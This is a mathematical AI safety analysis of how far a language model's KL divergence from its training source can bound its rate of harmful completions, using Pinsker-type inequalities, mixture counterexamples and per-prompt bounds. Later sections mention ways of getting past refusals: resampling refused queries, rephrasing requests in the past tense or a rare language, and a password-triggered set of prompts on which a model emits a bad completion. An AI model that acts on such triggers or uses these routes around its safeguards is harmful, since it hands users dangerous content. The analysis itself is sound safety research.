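Since P(E) = 0 in the running example, every entry is also a bound on Q(E). The divergence in the first row is only a billionth of a nat per token, but a service that gives a billion answers a day could still produce the event about 700,000 times a day without violating the bound. In the second row, it could do so 71 million times a day.

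Pinsker's bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber's when ε is below about 1.59 nats, though never by more than a factor of √2, as Canonne notes. Both bounds equal about 0.89 at that point, and Bretagnolle–Huber's is tighter for larger ε.

Some papers use the simpler form 1 − ½e^(−ε), which is always slightly weaker than the square-root form. It becomes tighter than Pinsker's bound at 1.63 nats, compared with 1.59 for the square-root form. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) credits the simpler form to Tsybakov, while *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), on training language models with delayed human feedback, credits it to Bretagnolle and Huber. Gerchinovitz and colleagues improve the factor of ½ to about 0.69, which gives a bound of 0.99997 at ε = 10.

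None of these bounds is useful for safety at large ε. If we know only that ε is at most 10, then under Bretagnolle–Huber an event that P never produces could still occur in up to 99.998% of Q's completions, and even the best possible bound on total variation only lowers that to about 99.995%. At 66 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 1 minus about 10⁻²⁹. Canonne describes the inequality as never vacuous, which is strictly correct because the bound is below 1, but no one would deploy a model because of a bound this weak.

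The inequality is popular because statisticians mostly want something else from it. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, points to its use in proving lower limits on the error of statistical estimates. There the aim is to show that two distributions overlap, so that nobody can always tell them apart from the data, and any guaranteed overlap above zero is informative. A safety argument needs nearly complete overlap. (Sason also mentions a bound by Vajda that is slightly tighter everywhere, but the last column of the table limits what any such refinement can gain.)

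Real pairs of distributions are often closer than the worst case. In simulations on a benchmark decision problem, *Retroactive Advantage Correction* takes the smaller of the Pinsker and 1 − ½e^(−ε) bounds and finds it about ten times too large when the KL divergence is small. This is some reason to think Pinsker's inequality overstates the danger for a typical model. But the argument would still fail with a bound ten times smaller, because at ε = 0.01 the slack would be 0.007, which is 7,000 times the target. Claiming the improvement for a particular model would also require knowing more about P and Q than their KL divergence.

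### Why events near one half set the price

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for total variation when ε is small, as the last column of the table shows, so a better conversion from KL to total variation would barely tighten the bound. But total variation is the wrong quantity to bound for a rare event, and the slopes in the proof show why.

The proof replaced 1/[q(1 − q)] with 4. At q = 1/2 the two are equal, and the replacement costs nothing. At q = 0.1 the true value is 11, at q = 0.01 it is 101, and at q = 0.000001 it is about a million. So the same change in probability uses up much more KL divergence near zero than near one half:

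- If P(E) is 50% and Q(E) is 51%, the two-outcome divergence is 0.0002 nats. Given that figure, Pinsker's inequality returns a gap of one percentage point, which is correct.
- If P(E) is 1% and Q(E) is 2%, the divergence is 0.0031 nats, about 16 times as much. Pinsker's inequality returns a gap of 3.9 points, when the true gap is one.

Knowing only that Q(E) is small doesn't help much. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof of a refined inequality by Ordentlich and Weinberger, in which the factor 2 in 2(q − p)² becomes

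ln[(1 − q)/q] / (1 − 2q)

This is the largest factor that works for every value of p. It equals 2 at q = 1/2 and rises slowly as q shrinks, to 2.7 at q = 0.1, 4.7 at q = 0.01 and 13.8 at q = 0.000001. It rises slowly because it has to work even when p = 1 − q, which for small q means an event that is almost certain under P and almost impossible under Q. A harmful completion is a different case because it should be rare under both.

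Events with probabilities near one half are common in long texts as well as in small examples. Let P be 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and let Q be 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Each toss contributes 0.0002 nats, so ε is 0.20 and Pinsker's bound is 0.316. The event with the largest gap is "more than 505 heads". Its probability is about 0.36 under P and 0.61 under Q, so the true total variation distance is 0.25. Errors too small to notice on any one toss add up to a large gap on this event, and Pinsker's inequality overstates that gap by only about a quarter.

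A language model's small habits can have the same effect. If it begins slightly too many sentences with "The", an event such as "more than 40 sentences begin with 'The'" may have quite different probabilities under P and Q, even though the habit harms nobody. Total variation is at least as large as that difference. It measures how well the best possible judge could tell the two sources apart. If a text is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best judge names the source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is about 62% for the tossed coins.

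So a large total variation distance between a model and real text may be entirely genuine and still have no bearing on poison recipes. Even someone who knew TV(P, Q) exactly, with no loss from any inequality, could only conclude that Q(E) is at most P(E) plus that distance. In the coin example this would leave 0.25 for every event, including those that P never produces.

The grouping step gives kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) ≤ ε for the single event E. The slack of √(ε/2) enters only when we replace the left side with the quadratic lower bound 2(P(E) − Q(E))², which holds for every event. Using the kl bound directly gives a much sharper result when P(E) is close to zero.

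## What is the best bound on a rare event that KL divergence allows?

The best bound is the largest Q(E) that satisfies kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) ≤ ε, called the *upper inverse* of kl. This largest value exists because, with P(E) fixed, the left side is zero at Q(E) = P(E), rises as Q(E) grows from there, and becomes infinite at Q(E) = 1. The upper inverse is never worse than Pinsker's bound, which replaces the left side with a quadratic.

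### An event that the reference never produces

In the running example, P(E) = 0. The first term of kl(0‖Q(E)) is then zero by convention and the second is ln[1/(1 − Q(E))], so the inequality becomes

−ln(1 − Q(E)) ≤ ε

which rearranges to

Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

The right side is at most ε, and almost equal to it when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, for example, it is 0.00995. For small ε, making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a divergence about ten times smaller, whereas with Pinsker's inequality, it takes one 100 times smaller.

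For "Always mix" in the bleach example, ε is 0.1218 and the bound is 0.115, while the true probability is 0.10. Pinsker's inequality gave 0.247, and even the exact total variation distance was 0.15, because P and Q differ most on a different event. The bound still exceeds the true probability because P and Q divide their probability among the three harmless completions slightly differently, which accounts for 0.0164 of the 0.1218 nats.

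To get Q(E) ≤ 0.000001 we now need

ε ≤ 10⁻⁶ nats per completion

or 10⁻⁹ nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality required 2 × 10⁻¹² nats per completion, so the direct route relaxes the requirement by a factor of half a million.

That is a big improvement, but current models are still far from meeting the new requirement. The central estimate of 66 nats for the best model on the August 2026 web text is 66 million times too large, down from about 30 trillion times. The uncertainty in the entropy is also still far larger than the target.

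The bound also applies to the set E of all completions with probability zero under P, so their combined probability under Q is at most 1 − e^(−ε). Sason (2015), in *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, derives the same result another way. He defines the Rényi divergence of order 0 as −ln of the probability that Q gives to the completions P can produce. Rényi divergences never decrease as the order rises, and the one of order 1 is the KL divergence, so the order-0 divergence is at most ε. A developer who worries about a thousand different recipes, none of which P ever produces, can therefore use this one bound for all of them instead of adding up a thousand bounds.

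### An event that the reference sometimes produces

When P(E) is above zero, no simple formula gives the upper inverse. Seldin recommends finding it by binary search, which works because kl(p‖q) is convex in q. The definition printed in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) has the arguments of kl in the wrong order, and a program that followed it would return a bound of zero for every event with P(E) = 0, whatever the value of ε.

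A formula is still useful for seeing how the bound behaves. Write p for P(E) and q for Q(E), and suppose q is larger than p, since otherwise there is nothing to bound. Seldin derives one from a *refined Pinsker inequality*:

kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)² / (2q)

The proof compares slopes, as for the ordinary inequality. Both sides are zero at q = p, and their slopes with respect to q are:

- for kl(p‖q): (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]
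- for (q − p)²/(2q): (q − p)(q + p) / (2q²)

Since p is less than q, the sum q + p is less than 2q, so the second slope is less than (q − p)/q. The first slope is at least (q − p)/q, so kl rises faster than the other function and stays above it.

Ordinary Pinsker has 2(q − p)² on the right. The refined version divides by 2q instead, which makes it stronger whenever q is below 1/4, and much stronger when q is tiny. Combining it with kl(p‖q) ≤ ε gives (q − p)² ≤ 2qε. Writing d for q − p turns this into d² ≤ 2εd + 2pε, and solving the quadratic gives

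d ≤ ε + √(ε² + 2pε)

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + √(2P(E)ε) + 2ε

The middle term is the geometric mean of the other two, so it always lies between them. The whole sum is therefore at most three times the larger of P(E) and 2ε.

If ε is far below P(E), the first term dominates and the model must produce the event at nearly the reference rate. For an event with P(E) = 0.000001, keeping the excess over that rate to about 10% requires a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. If ε is far above P(E), the last term dominates and the bound hardly depends on P(E).

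At P(E) = 0 this formula gives 2ε, although the exact answer is just under ε. A slightly different argument removes the factor of two. The second term of kl(p‖q) is at least q − p, because ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x, so

kl(p‖q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + q − p

Now write q = p(1 + u), where u is the relative excess. The inequality kl(p‖q) ≤ ε then implies

u − ln(1 + u) ≤ ε/p

Let s = √(2ε/p). Since e^s ≥ 1 + s + s²/2, the left side is already at least s²/2 = ε/p when u = s + s²/2. It increases with u, so u can't be larger than s + s²/2. Multiplying by p gives

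Q(E) ≤ P(E) + √(2P(E)ε) + ε

The table compares these bounds for an event that P produces once in a million completions. Each entry is the number of times per million completions that Q could produce it.

| ε (nats per completion) | Upper inverse of kl | Formula ending in ε | Formula ending in 2ε | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 72 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.15 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 708 |
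| 0.0002 | 206 | 221 | 421 | 10,001 |
| 0.01 | 9,960 | 10,142 | 20,142 | 70,712 |

*Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) proves a looser bound without a square root, Q(E) ≤ 2(P(E) + ε). This bound also follows from the formula ending in ε, because √(2pε) is at most p + ε/2. It is easy to compute mentally, and in the third row it gives 402 per million.

The third row is the example in which Pinsker's inequality allowed 10,001 cases in a million, but the true limit is 206. If the developer filters the source until P(E) is zero, the limit only drops to 200, so filtering still has little effect on the bound when ε is much larger than P(E). In the first row, where ε is much smaller than P(E), the same filtering would lower the limit from 1.15 per million to 0.01.

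The one-in-a-million target is also harder to reach when the event has a nonzero probability under P. If P(E) is one in ten million, ε must be below 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. The limit falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ when P(E) is one in two million, and to 5 × 10⁻⁹ when it is nine in ten million. If P(E) is one in a million, ε must be 0.

For common events, the two probabilities can differ by about √(ε/2), since Pinsker's inequality is almost exact when P(E) is near one half. The formulas above are meant for rare events. When P(E) is above 1/4, they are worse than Pinsker's inequality because √(2P(E)ε) is larger than √(ε/2).

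Researchers who prove generalization bounds for classifiers have long known this. A PAC-Bayes bound, which covers predictors chosen partly at random, limits kl(training error‖true error) to a complexity term divided by the number of training examples n. Here the training error corresponds to P(E) and the true error to Q(E). *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) notes that Pinsker's inequality loosens such a bound significantly, especially when the training error is close to zero. If the limit on kl is 0.01 and the classifier makes no training errors, Pinsker's inequality bounds the true error by 7.1%, while the upper inverse bounds it by 1.0%. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* states that the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training error is zero.

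### Why no proof can do better

The mixture model shows that 1 − e^(−ε) is the best possible bound when P(E) = 0. Take a source P that never produces a certain bad completion, and a model Q that follows P with probability 1 − η and otherwise emits that completion. Every completion y that P can produce then has

Q(y) = (1 − η) × P(y)

The log of the ratio P(y)/Q(y) is −ln(1 − η) for all of these completions, so the average over text from P is the same number:

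KL(P‖Q) = −ln(1 − η)

If η = 1 − e^(−ε), the model's KL divergence is exactly ε, and the model produces the bad completion with exactly the probability that the bound allows. Any smaller bound based on ε and P(E) = 0 alone would therefore be false for this model. This is true whether we know ε exactly or only have an upper limit on it.

A model that emits the bad completion one time in a million has a KL divergence of about 0.000001 nats. If the log loss is around 2 nats per token, or 2,000 nats for the completion, the bad behavior raises the total log loss by one part in two billion.

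The same construction works when P(E) is above zero. The model Q follows P with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws a completion from P conditioned on E. P and Q then differ only in the total probability they assign to E. The divergences within E and outside E, in the chain rule from the proof of Pinsker's inequality, are therefore both zero, and KL(P‖Q) equals kl(P(E)‖Q(E)). Gerchinovitz and colleagues note more generally that the reduction to two outcomes can hold with equality. So the upper inverse of kl is the best bound for every value of P(E).

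So we can avoid the square root for rare events, but not the additive slack. Suppose P produces an event once in a trillion completions and ε is 10⁻⁶. The mixture can then produce it about once in a million completions, a million times as often as P. We can make this ratio as large as we like by shrinking P(E) while keeping ε the same. A KL bound above zero therefore never implies a multiplicative bound Q(E) ≤ c·P(E).

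The mixture chooses between two whole completions, but any distribution over completions can also be generated one token at a time, as a language model does. In the bleach example, let Q follow P with probability 0.9 and otherwise write "Always mix". Q then writes "Always" first with probability 0.325, compared with 0.25 under P, and follows it with "mix" with probability 0.31. The first position contributes 0.0134 nats to the KL divergence and the second contributes 0.0919, for a total of 0.1054, which is −ln 0.9.

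*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes a similar point about image models with a more extreme mixture, and credits the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. The mixture draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as white noise, the other 99%. Its log loss exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Different models' losses on 32-by-32-pixel photographs could differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 would be hardly noticeable. For a 1,000-token completion, it would be less than 0.005 nats per token.

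Theis and colleagues also point out that such a mixture can do well at practical tasks like filling in missing pixels. The visible part of a real image is far more likely under the good model than under noise, so the mixture's predictions for the rest come almost entirely from the good model. The same would happen with text. Suppose the bad component picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, for a loss of 11.5 nats per token, and the good component's loss is around 2 nats. Each token of real text then typically multiplies the odds in favor of the good component by about 13,000. After a few words of real text, the mixture would predict the next word about as well as the good model alone, even though it generates noise 99% of the time without a prompt.

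A bound based on ε has to hold for every model with that divergence, including a mixture like this, even though training is unlikely to produce one. A model with low log loss can also put probability in the wrong places for a more ordinary reason. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from several clusters by minimizing KL divergence. The fitted distribution avoids giving any data point a very low probability, but as a result it puts a lot of probability in regions where there is no data.

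A one-dimensional version shows how large this effect can be. Let the data come equally from two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at −5 and 5. The single bell curve with the lowest log loss is centered at 0 and has a standard deviation of about 5.1. Values between −2 and 2 make up 0.14% of the data but 30% of the samples from the fitted curve, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.94 nats. The effect should be much weaker in a large language model, which is far more flexible than one bell curve, but it can occur without a deliberately built mixture.

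Under the model, the events that P never produces have a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 0.01, at most 9,950 non-overlapping events of this kind can each have a probability of one in a million or more. There are around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible completions, so nearly all of them have a negligible probability. This is some reason to expect that a particular bad completion does too. But nearly all possible completions are gibberish, whereas a poison recipe is fluent text on a topic that people ask about. If the model puts stray probability anywhere, it is more likely to put it on text of that kind than on a random string, and the KL divergence does not determine which completions receive it.

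### What realistic divergences allow

The table below gives the best possible bound for a range of divergences when P(E) = 0. The last column applies the bound to a service that gives a billion answers a day.

| ε (nats per completion) | Pinsker | Best possible bound on Q(E) | Permitted cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00071 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.00995 | 10 million |
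| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.095 | 95 million |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.632 | 632 million |
| 3 | 1.22 (vacuous) | 0.950 | 950 million |
| 120 | 7.75 (vacuous) | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 1 billion |

The last two rows use the earlier estimates for the best model on FineWeb-Edu, which are 3 nats for a text of 100 bytes and about 120 nats for one of 4,000 bytes. For an event that never happens in the source, the best bound that KL divergence allows on the model's probability is therefore 95% for a text of one long sentence and practically 100% for a text of several paragraphs.

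The bound improves on Pinsker's inequality mainly in the upper rows, but no current model falls in those rows. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the bound is 700 times smaller than Pinsker's, at ε = 1 it is 11% smaller, and at 120 nats there is no practical difference. The mixture model is a counterexample to any sharper bound, so a better inequality can't make the argument work for today's models.

These figures are limits on what a proof can exclude, not estimates of what models do. The figure for ε = 3 is 95% because some conceivable model with that divergence would produce poison recipes in 95% of its answers, but nothing in the calculation makes this behavior likely.

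When Angell and colleagues sampled real models repeatedly at temperature 1, the number of queries that had drawn at least one harmful output rose significantly. They concluded that in many contexts the probability of a harmful output is low but not zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that training for low average loss leaves models open to very undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. It studies probabilities as low as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, too small to measure by plain sampling. A rate of 10⁻⁷ and a rate of 50% are both consistent with ε = 3, so telling them apart requires evidence other than the log loss.

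### What a perfect model would inherit

Even a model with ε = 0 would only match its source, so it would produce harmful text as often as the source does.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, built an early theoretical account of harmful outputs on this idea. In their framework, a prompt asks about a concept, and an unknown "world" distribution determines the right answers. A concept is harmful if the world distribution gives harmful answers to it with probability at least 1 − η. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the average total variation distance between the model and the world distribution. If that distance is small for a harmful concept, the model must also give harmful answers with high probability, such as at least 70% when η = 0.1 and the distance is 0.2. They conclude that a model that performs well after pretraining will reproduce harmful behavior from its training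 text.

The argument depends on the total variation distance being small, and Su and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to argue that training makes it small. However, the answers they consider are long texts, and at the divergences estimated for long texts the inequality doesn't constrain the distance. Their conclusion may well be true of real models, but this argument doesn't show that it follows from a low log loss.

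The two-outcome inequality also gives a lower bound on Q(E), which makes the problem easy to see. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses it to show that a model at a finite KL divergence from a source with some invalid text must itself give invalid text a probability above zero. How far above zero depends on ε. Solving kl(P(E)‖Q(E)) ≤ ε for the smallest Q(E) gives, by Seldin's version of the refined Pinsker inequality,

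Q(E) ≥ P(E) − √(2P(E)ε)

If 1% of the source text contains the event and ε is 0.0001, the model must produce it between 0.86% and 1.15% of the time, which is close to the source's rate. At ε = 3, this formula gives a negative number, which is useless as a lower bound. The exact lower bound is still above zero, but the model can produce the event with any probability from about 10⁻¹³³ to 0.95.

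## What can still happen on a single prompt when the average over prompts is small?

The bounds so far treated Q(E) as one number, but a model has a separate probability Q(E | x) for every prompt x, and a loss bound covers only an average over prompts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, write this average out. A prompt x comes from a distribution μ, the reference completion comes from P(· | x), and

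ε = Σₓ μ(x) × ε(x), where ε(x) = KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))

Training text isn't divided into prompts and completions, but we can treat the opening of a document as the prompt x and the rest as the completion. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the whole document is the KL of the opening plus the average of ε(x) over openings drawn from P. Neither term can be negative, so a bound on the whole-document KL also bounds the average of ε(x). Here μ is the distribution of openings in real text, which may be very different from what users type.

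### The average probability stays small

If P never produces the event after prompt x, the best bound from the previous section applies to that prompt alone: Q(E | x) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε(x)). The function 1 − e^(−ε) is concave, meaning that its curve bends downward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over several points is at most its value at the average point, so

average of Q(E | x) ≤ average of 1 − e^(−ε(x)) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

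If two equally common prompts have divergences of 0 and 2 nats, their bounds are 0 and 0.865, which average 0.432. Applying the bound to the average divergence of 1 nat gives a weaker bound of 0.632.

The same holds when P sometimes produces the event. The two-outcome divergence kl(p‖q) is jointly convex in p and q, so the bound given by the upper inverse of kl also holds for the event's average probabilities under P and Q.

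If a service's prompts really come from μ, a bound on the average therefore limits the expected number of harmful answers as well as the same bound on every prompt would. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a billion answers a day would include at most about 1,000 harmful ones on average. But those 1,000 could be spread evenly over all prompts, or nearly all of them could come from a few hundred prompts.

### How many prompts can be bad

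Since ε(x) is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how many prompts can have a large one. If more than a share ε/a of prompts had a divergence of at least a, those prompts alone would push the average above ε. A prompt with Q(E | x) ≥ t must have a divergence of at least −ln(1 − t), so when P never produces the event,

share of prompts with Q(E | x) ≥ t is at most ε / (−ln(1 − t))

| Probability of the event on a prompt | Nats needed on that prompt | Permitted share of prompts, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Permitted share of prompts, ε = 0.01 |
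|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 in 690,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.22% |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 1 in 13.8 million | 0.07% |

Raising the probability of the event from 0 to 0.99 on one prompt adds only 4.6 nats to the log loss on that prompt, or less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The loss becomes infinite only if the probability is exactly 1, because the model then gives zero probability to every completion that P produces.

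The first row understates the risk, because a user can submit the same prompt repeatedly. At 1% per attempt, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one harmful completion. Jones and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling responses to a query the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions.

Sampling settings also affect how likely an event is on a single prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies models that always output the most likely next token, so each prompt either always produces a given token or never does. If the event is a single bad token, a probability just above one half is enough to make it certain, and a log loss of 0.69 nats on that prompt is enough to allow this.

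Concentrating the harm on a few prompts lowers the total number of harmful answers. If the event has probability 0.99 on some prompts and 0 on the rest, an ε of 10⁻⁶ allows about 217 such prompts in a billion, which produce about 215 harmful answers a day instead of 1,000. But anyone who knows one of the bad prompts can get the harmful answer almost every time.

At the divergences estimated for current models, Markov's inequality excludes little or nothing. With ε = 3, the earlier estimate for a text of about one sentence, 65% of prompts could produce the event with probability 0.99, and with ε = 66 all of them could.

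### A model that fails only on rare prompts

A small change to the mixture model shows that Markov's inequality is exact here. Choose a set R of rare prompts with a total weight of w under μ. On every prompt outside R, let Q equal P. On prompts in R, let Q follow P with probability 1 − t and otherwise emit the bad completion. The divergence is then −ln(1 − t) on each prompt in R and zero elsewhere, so

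ε = w × (−ln(1 − t))

With t = 0.99 and w = 2.17 × 10⁻⁷, or one prompt in 4.6 million, the average divergence is 2.17 × 10⁻⁷ × 4.605 = 10⁻⁶ nats. This is the same rise in log loss as for the earlier mixture that emits the bad completion one time in a million. The new model's average probability of the event is 0.99 × 2.17 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 4.7 million, well below the one-in-a-million target. But on any prompt in R, the model still produces the bad completion 99 times in 100.

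R could be the set of prompts that contain a certain password. A less contrived example is chemistry questions in a language that rarely appears in the training text.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use a similar construction to argue that low loss can't explain why language models learn from examples in a prompt. Each prompt lists n solved examples of a task and then a new case. They start from a source P whose most likely next token is the right answer once n is large enough. They then build a model that matches P except after these prompts, where they move just enough probability from the most likely answer to the runner-up to swap their order.

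The swap adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence on each such prompt, and under their assumptions the total weight of these prompts shrinks exponentially as n grows. If each added example halved that weight, it would be at most about one in a million at 20 examples, and the average divergence would be at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The altered model would still rank a wrong answer first on every prompt of this form. Reizinger and colleagues don't claim that training produces such models. They point out that real models do learn from examples, and conclude that something other than the loss must explain why.

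### A large average can mislead as well

A few prompts can account for most or all of an average divergence of 66 nats. If one prompt in 100 has a divergence of 6,600 nats and the rest have none, the average is still 66, and the average probability of the event could be at most 1%. Chen and colleagues show that this imbalance can arise in ordinary learning. A learner that has never seen a rare type of response may give it almost no probability, which greatly increases the KL divergence even if the learner predicts everything else well. They expect the effect to be especially strong when prompts are very varied.

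They therefore study how often the ratio P/Q is large, rather than the average of its logarithm. For prompts from μ and completions from P, they prove that the share with P(y | x) ≥ N × Q(y | x) is at most ε/(ln N − 1), for any N above e. This resembles the bound on prompts, but has an extra 1 in the denominator because the logarithm of the ratio can be negative for a single completion, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the share is at most 0.17%. But this limits how often the model gives too little probability to text that P produces. With a poison recipe that P never produces, the problem is that the model may give it too much.

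If we knew ε(x) for every prompt, we could average 1 − e^(−ε(x)) and might get a much better bound than ε alone allows. But the divergences of single prompts, like ε itself, depend on the unknown P, as Chen and colleagues stress. We can't identify the prompts with high divergence by their high log loss, because some subjects are harder to predict than others. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reports that when models are trained to do well on their worst topics, the log loss puts too much emphasis on topics with high entropy.

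### Prompts with little or no weight

For a single prompt x, the bound on the average implies only that ε(x) ≤ ε/μ(x). With ε = 10⁻⁶, this guarantees that Q(E | x) is below one half only if x makes up more than one in 690,000 prompts. A few stock phrases might be that common. But a specific 100-token passage, at about 2 nats per token, has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, so the limit on its divergence is about 10⁸¹ nats, which is too large to rule anything out.

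A prompt with μ(x) = 0 has no effect on the average, so we could replace the model's answers to it with anything and ε would stay the same. Under the token-level bounds described earlier, every new prompt has μ(x) = 0.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this with an artificial language in which every text is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. No text in this language can begin with a prompt such as "abaa", so that prompt has probability zero under P. They trained a small model only on correct texts, then gave it impossible prompts of eight letters and checked whether its completions at least made the numbers of a's and b's equal. On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% of the completions did.

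They also trained two other models with an extra training signal on impossible prompts, one rewarding equal numbers of the letters and the other working against them. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates, so the loss didn't determine what they did on these prompts. Training still affected the ordinary model's behavior there, since an untrained one scored zero. Training can therefore carry a rule over to prompts that the loss ignores, which gives some hope that good behavior will carry over too, but a score of 43.7% on such a simple rule is a reason not to count on it.

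### When the prompts change

People rarely use a model on the same distribution of prompts that supplied its loss bound. Let μ′ be the new distribution, and suppose that it gives no prompt more than c times its old weight. If P(· | x) is unchanged for each prompt, then

new average = Σₓ μ′(x) × ε(x) ≤ c × Σₓ μ(x) × ε(x) = cε

The step works because ε(x) is never negative. So if P never produces the event, the event's average probability under the new distribution is at most 1 − e^(−cε). Chen and colleagues assume the same prompts before and after further training, and likewise say that a mismatch would add a coefficient for the shift to their results.

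Suppose questions about toxic reactions make up one in 10,000 of the old prompts and one in 100 of those sent to a chemistry assistant. If the mix of questions within that group stays the same and no other type of prompt becomes more than 100 times as common, c is 100. An ε of 10⁻⁶ then guarantees that the event happens at most 100 times per million answers on average. To get back to one in a million, ε would have to be 10⁻⁸.

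No factor smaller than c would work in general. If the new users send only prompts from the set R above, the average divergence rises from 10⁻⁶ to 4.6 nats, which is a factor of 4.6 million. In that case c is at least 4.6 million, and it is exactly 4.6 million when the relative weights within R stay the same.

A c of 100 also covers any group that makes up at least 1% of the old prompts, because singling out that group multiplies its weight by at most 100. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* describes conditional value at risk, a training objective for achieving low loss on every group above a chosen size. With no minimum size, the worst case is a single data point, which the paper calls far too conservative for training. For safety, a single prompt may be the case that matters, because a user can find one that works and share it.

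c can become enormous without any hostile intent. Developers often put a fixed block of instructions before every user's message. If only one in a billion training documents opened with that block, c is at least a billion, because every prompt now opens with it. Then cε is at least 1,000 nats even for ε = 10⁻⁶, and the bound is vacuous even though users are asking the same questions as before.

If the new distribution includes prompts that had no weight before, no finite c exists and no bound on the average divergence follows. We can still bound the event's average probability by setting aside the prompts whose weight grew by more than a chosen factor c. If they make up a share s of the new prompts, the average probability is at most cε + s. We add s because the event could be certain on all of those prompts. If one new prompt in 1,000 is of a kind that the old distribution lacked, this bound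 is at least 0.001, however small ε is.

Users who want a harmful answer will look for such prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviors by assuming that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The changes needed can be small. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain that a chatbot trained to refuse a fixed set of harmful requests may refuse an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the range of natural prompts, so a low average loss on the training set is weak evidence about the loss on other prompts. Their evidence comes from models that have had safety training,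 but it shows that failures on unusual prompts also occur outside constructed examples.

The choice of prompt also changes the event's probability under P. Averaged over the openings of real documents, the probability that a poison recipe follows might be one in a billion, but when x is the first half of such a recipe, P(E | x) might be 0.9. If a user types in that first half, a model with ε(x) = 0 would complete the recipe nine times in ten.

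## How much data or testing would a one-in-a-million bound need?

For an event that P never produces, a bound of one in a million requires a KL divergence of at most 10⁻⁶ nats per completion. No current model is near that value. To establish such a bound, a developer could rely on a theorem about training on enough data or measure the loss on fresh text very precisely, but either would take more than 10¹⁵ completions. Checking the model's own output for the event takes about three million completions.

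### Training on enough data

Learning theory has a guarantee that needs neither the KL divergence nor the entropy. It bounds the *Hellinger distance* D, whose square is

D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where the sum runs over all completions. D² is 0 when P and Q are identical and 2 when they have no completion in common. (Some authors halve it.) If P never produces E, each completion in E adds (0 − √Q(y))² = Q(y) to the sum. No other term is negative, so

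Q(E) ≤ D²

In the bleach example, D² is 0.111, and "Always mix" contributes 0.10 of that. The KL divergence gave a bound of 0.115 for the same event.

Suppose a developer has n independent completions from P and a list of M candidate models, one of which is P itself. The developer picks the candidate with the lowest training loss, which statisticians call *maximum likelihood*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model has

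D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses this guarantee to study how machines learn from demonstrations, with language models as a special case. The proof starts from the definition of D². Expanding the square gives D² = 2 − 2 Σ√(P(y)Q(y)), so the average of √(Q(y)/P(y)) over text from P is 1 − D²/2. Over n independent completions, the product of these square roots averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). A candidate Q can be chosen over P only if it gives the data at least as much probability as P does, which makes the product at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most e^(−nD²/2). The chance that any candidate with D² above t is chosen is therefore at most M × e^(−nt/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

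A model with a billion parameters at 4 bits each is one of 2^(4,000,000,000) candidates, so ln M is about 2.8 × 10⁹ nats. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶, the developer needs

n ≈ 2 × 2.8 × 10⁹ / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁵ completions

At 1,000 tokens each, that is 5.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens, or more than four million times the size of the Amber corpus. Storing the model at 1 bit per parameter, as the best compression-based loss bounds do, would divide this number by only four.

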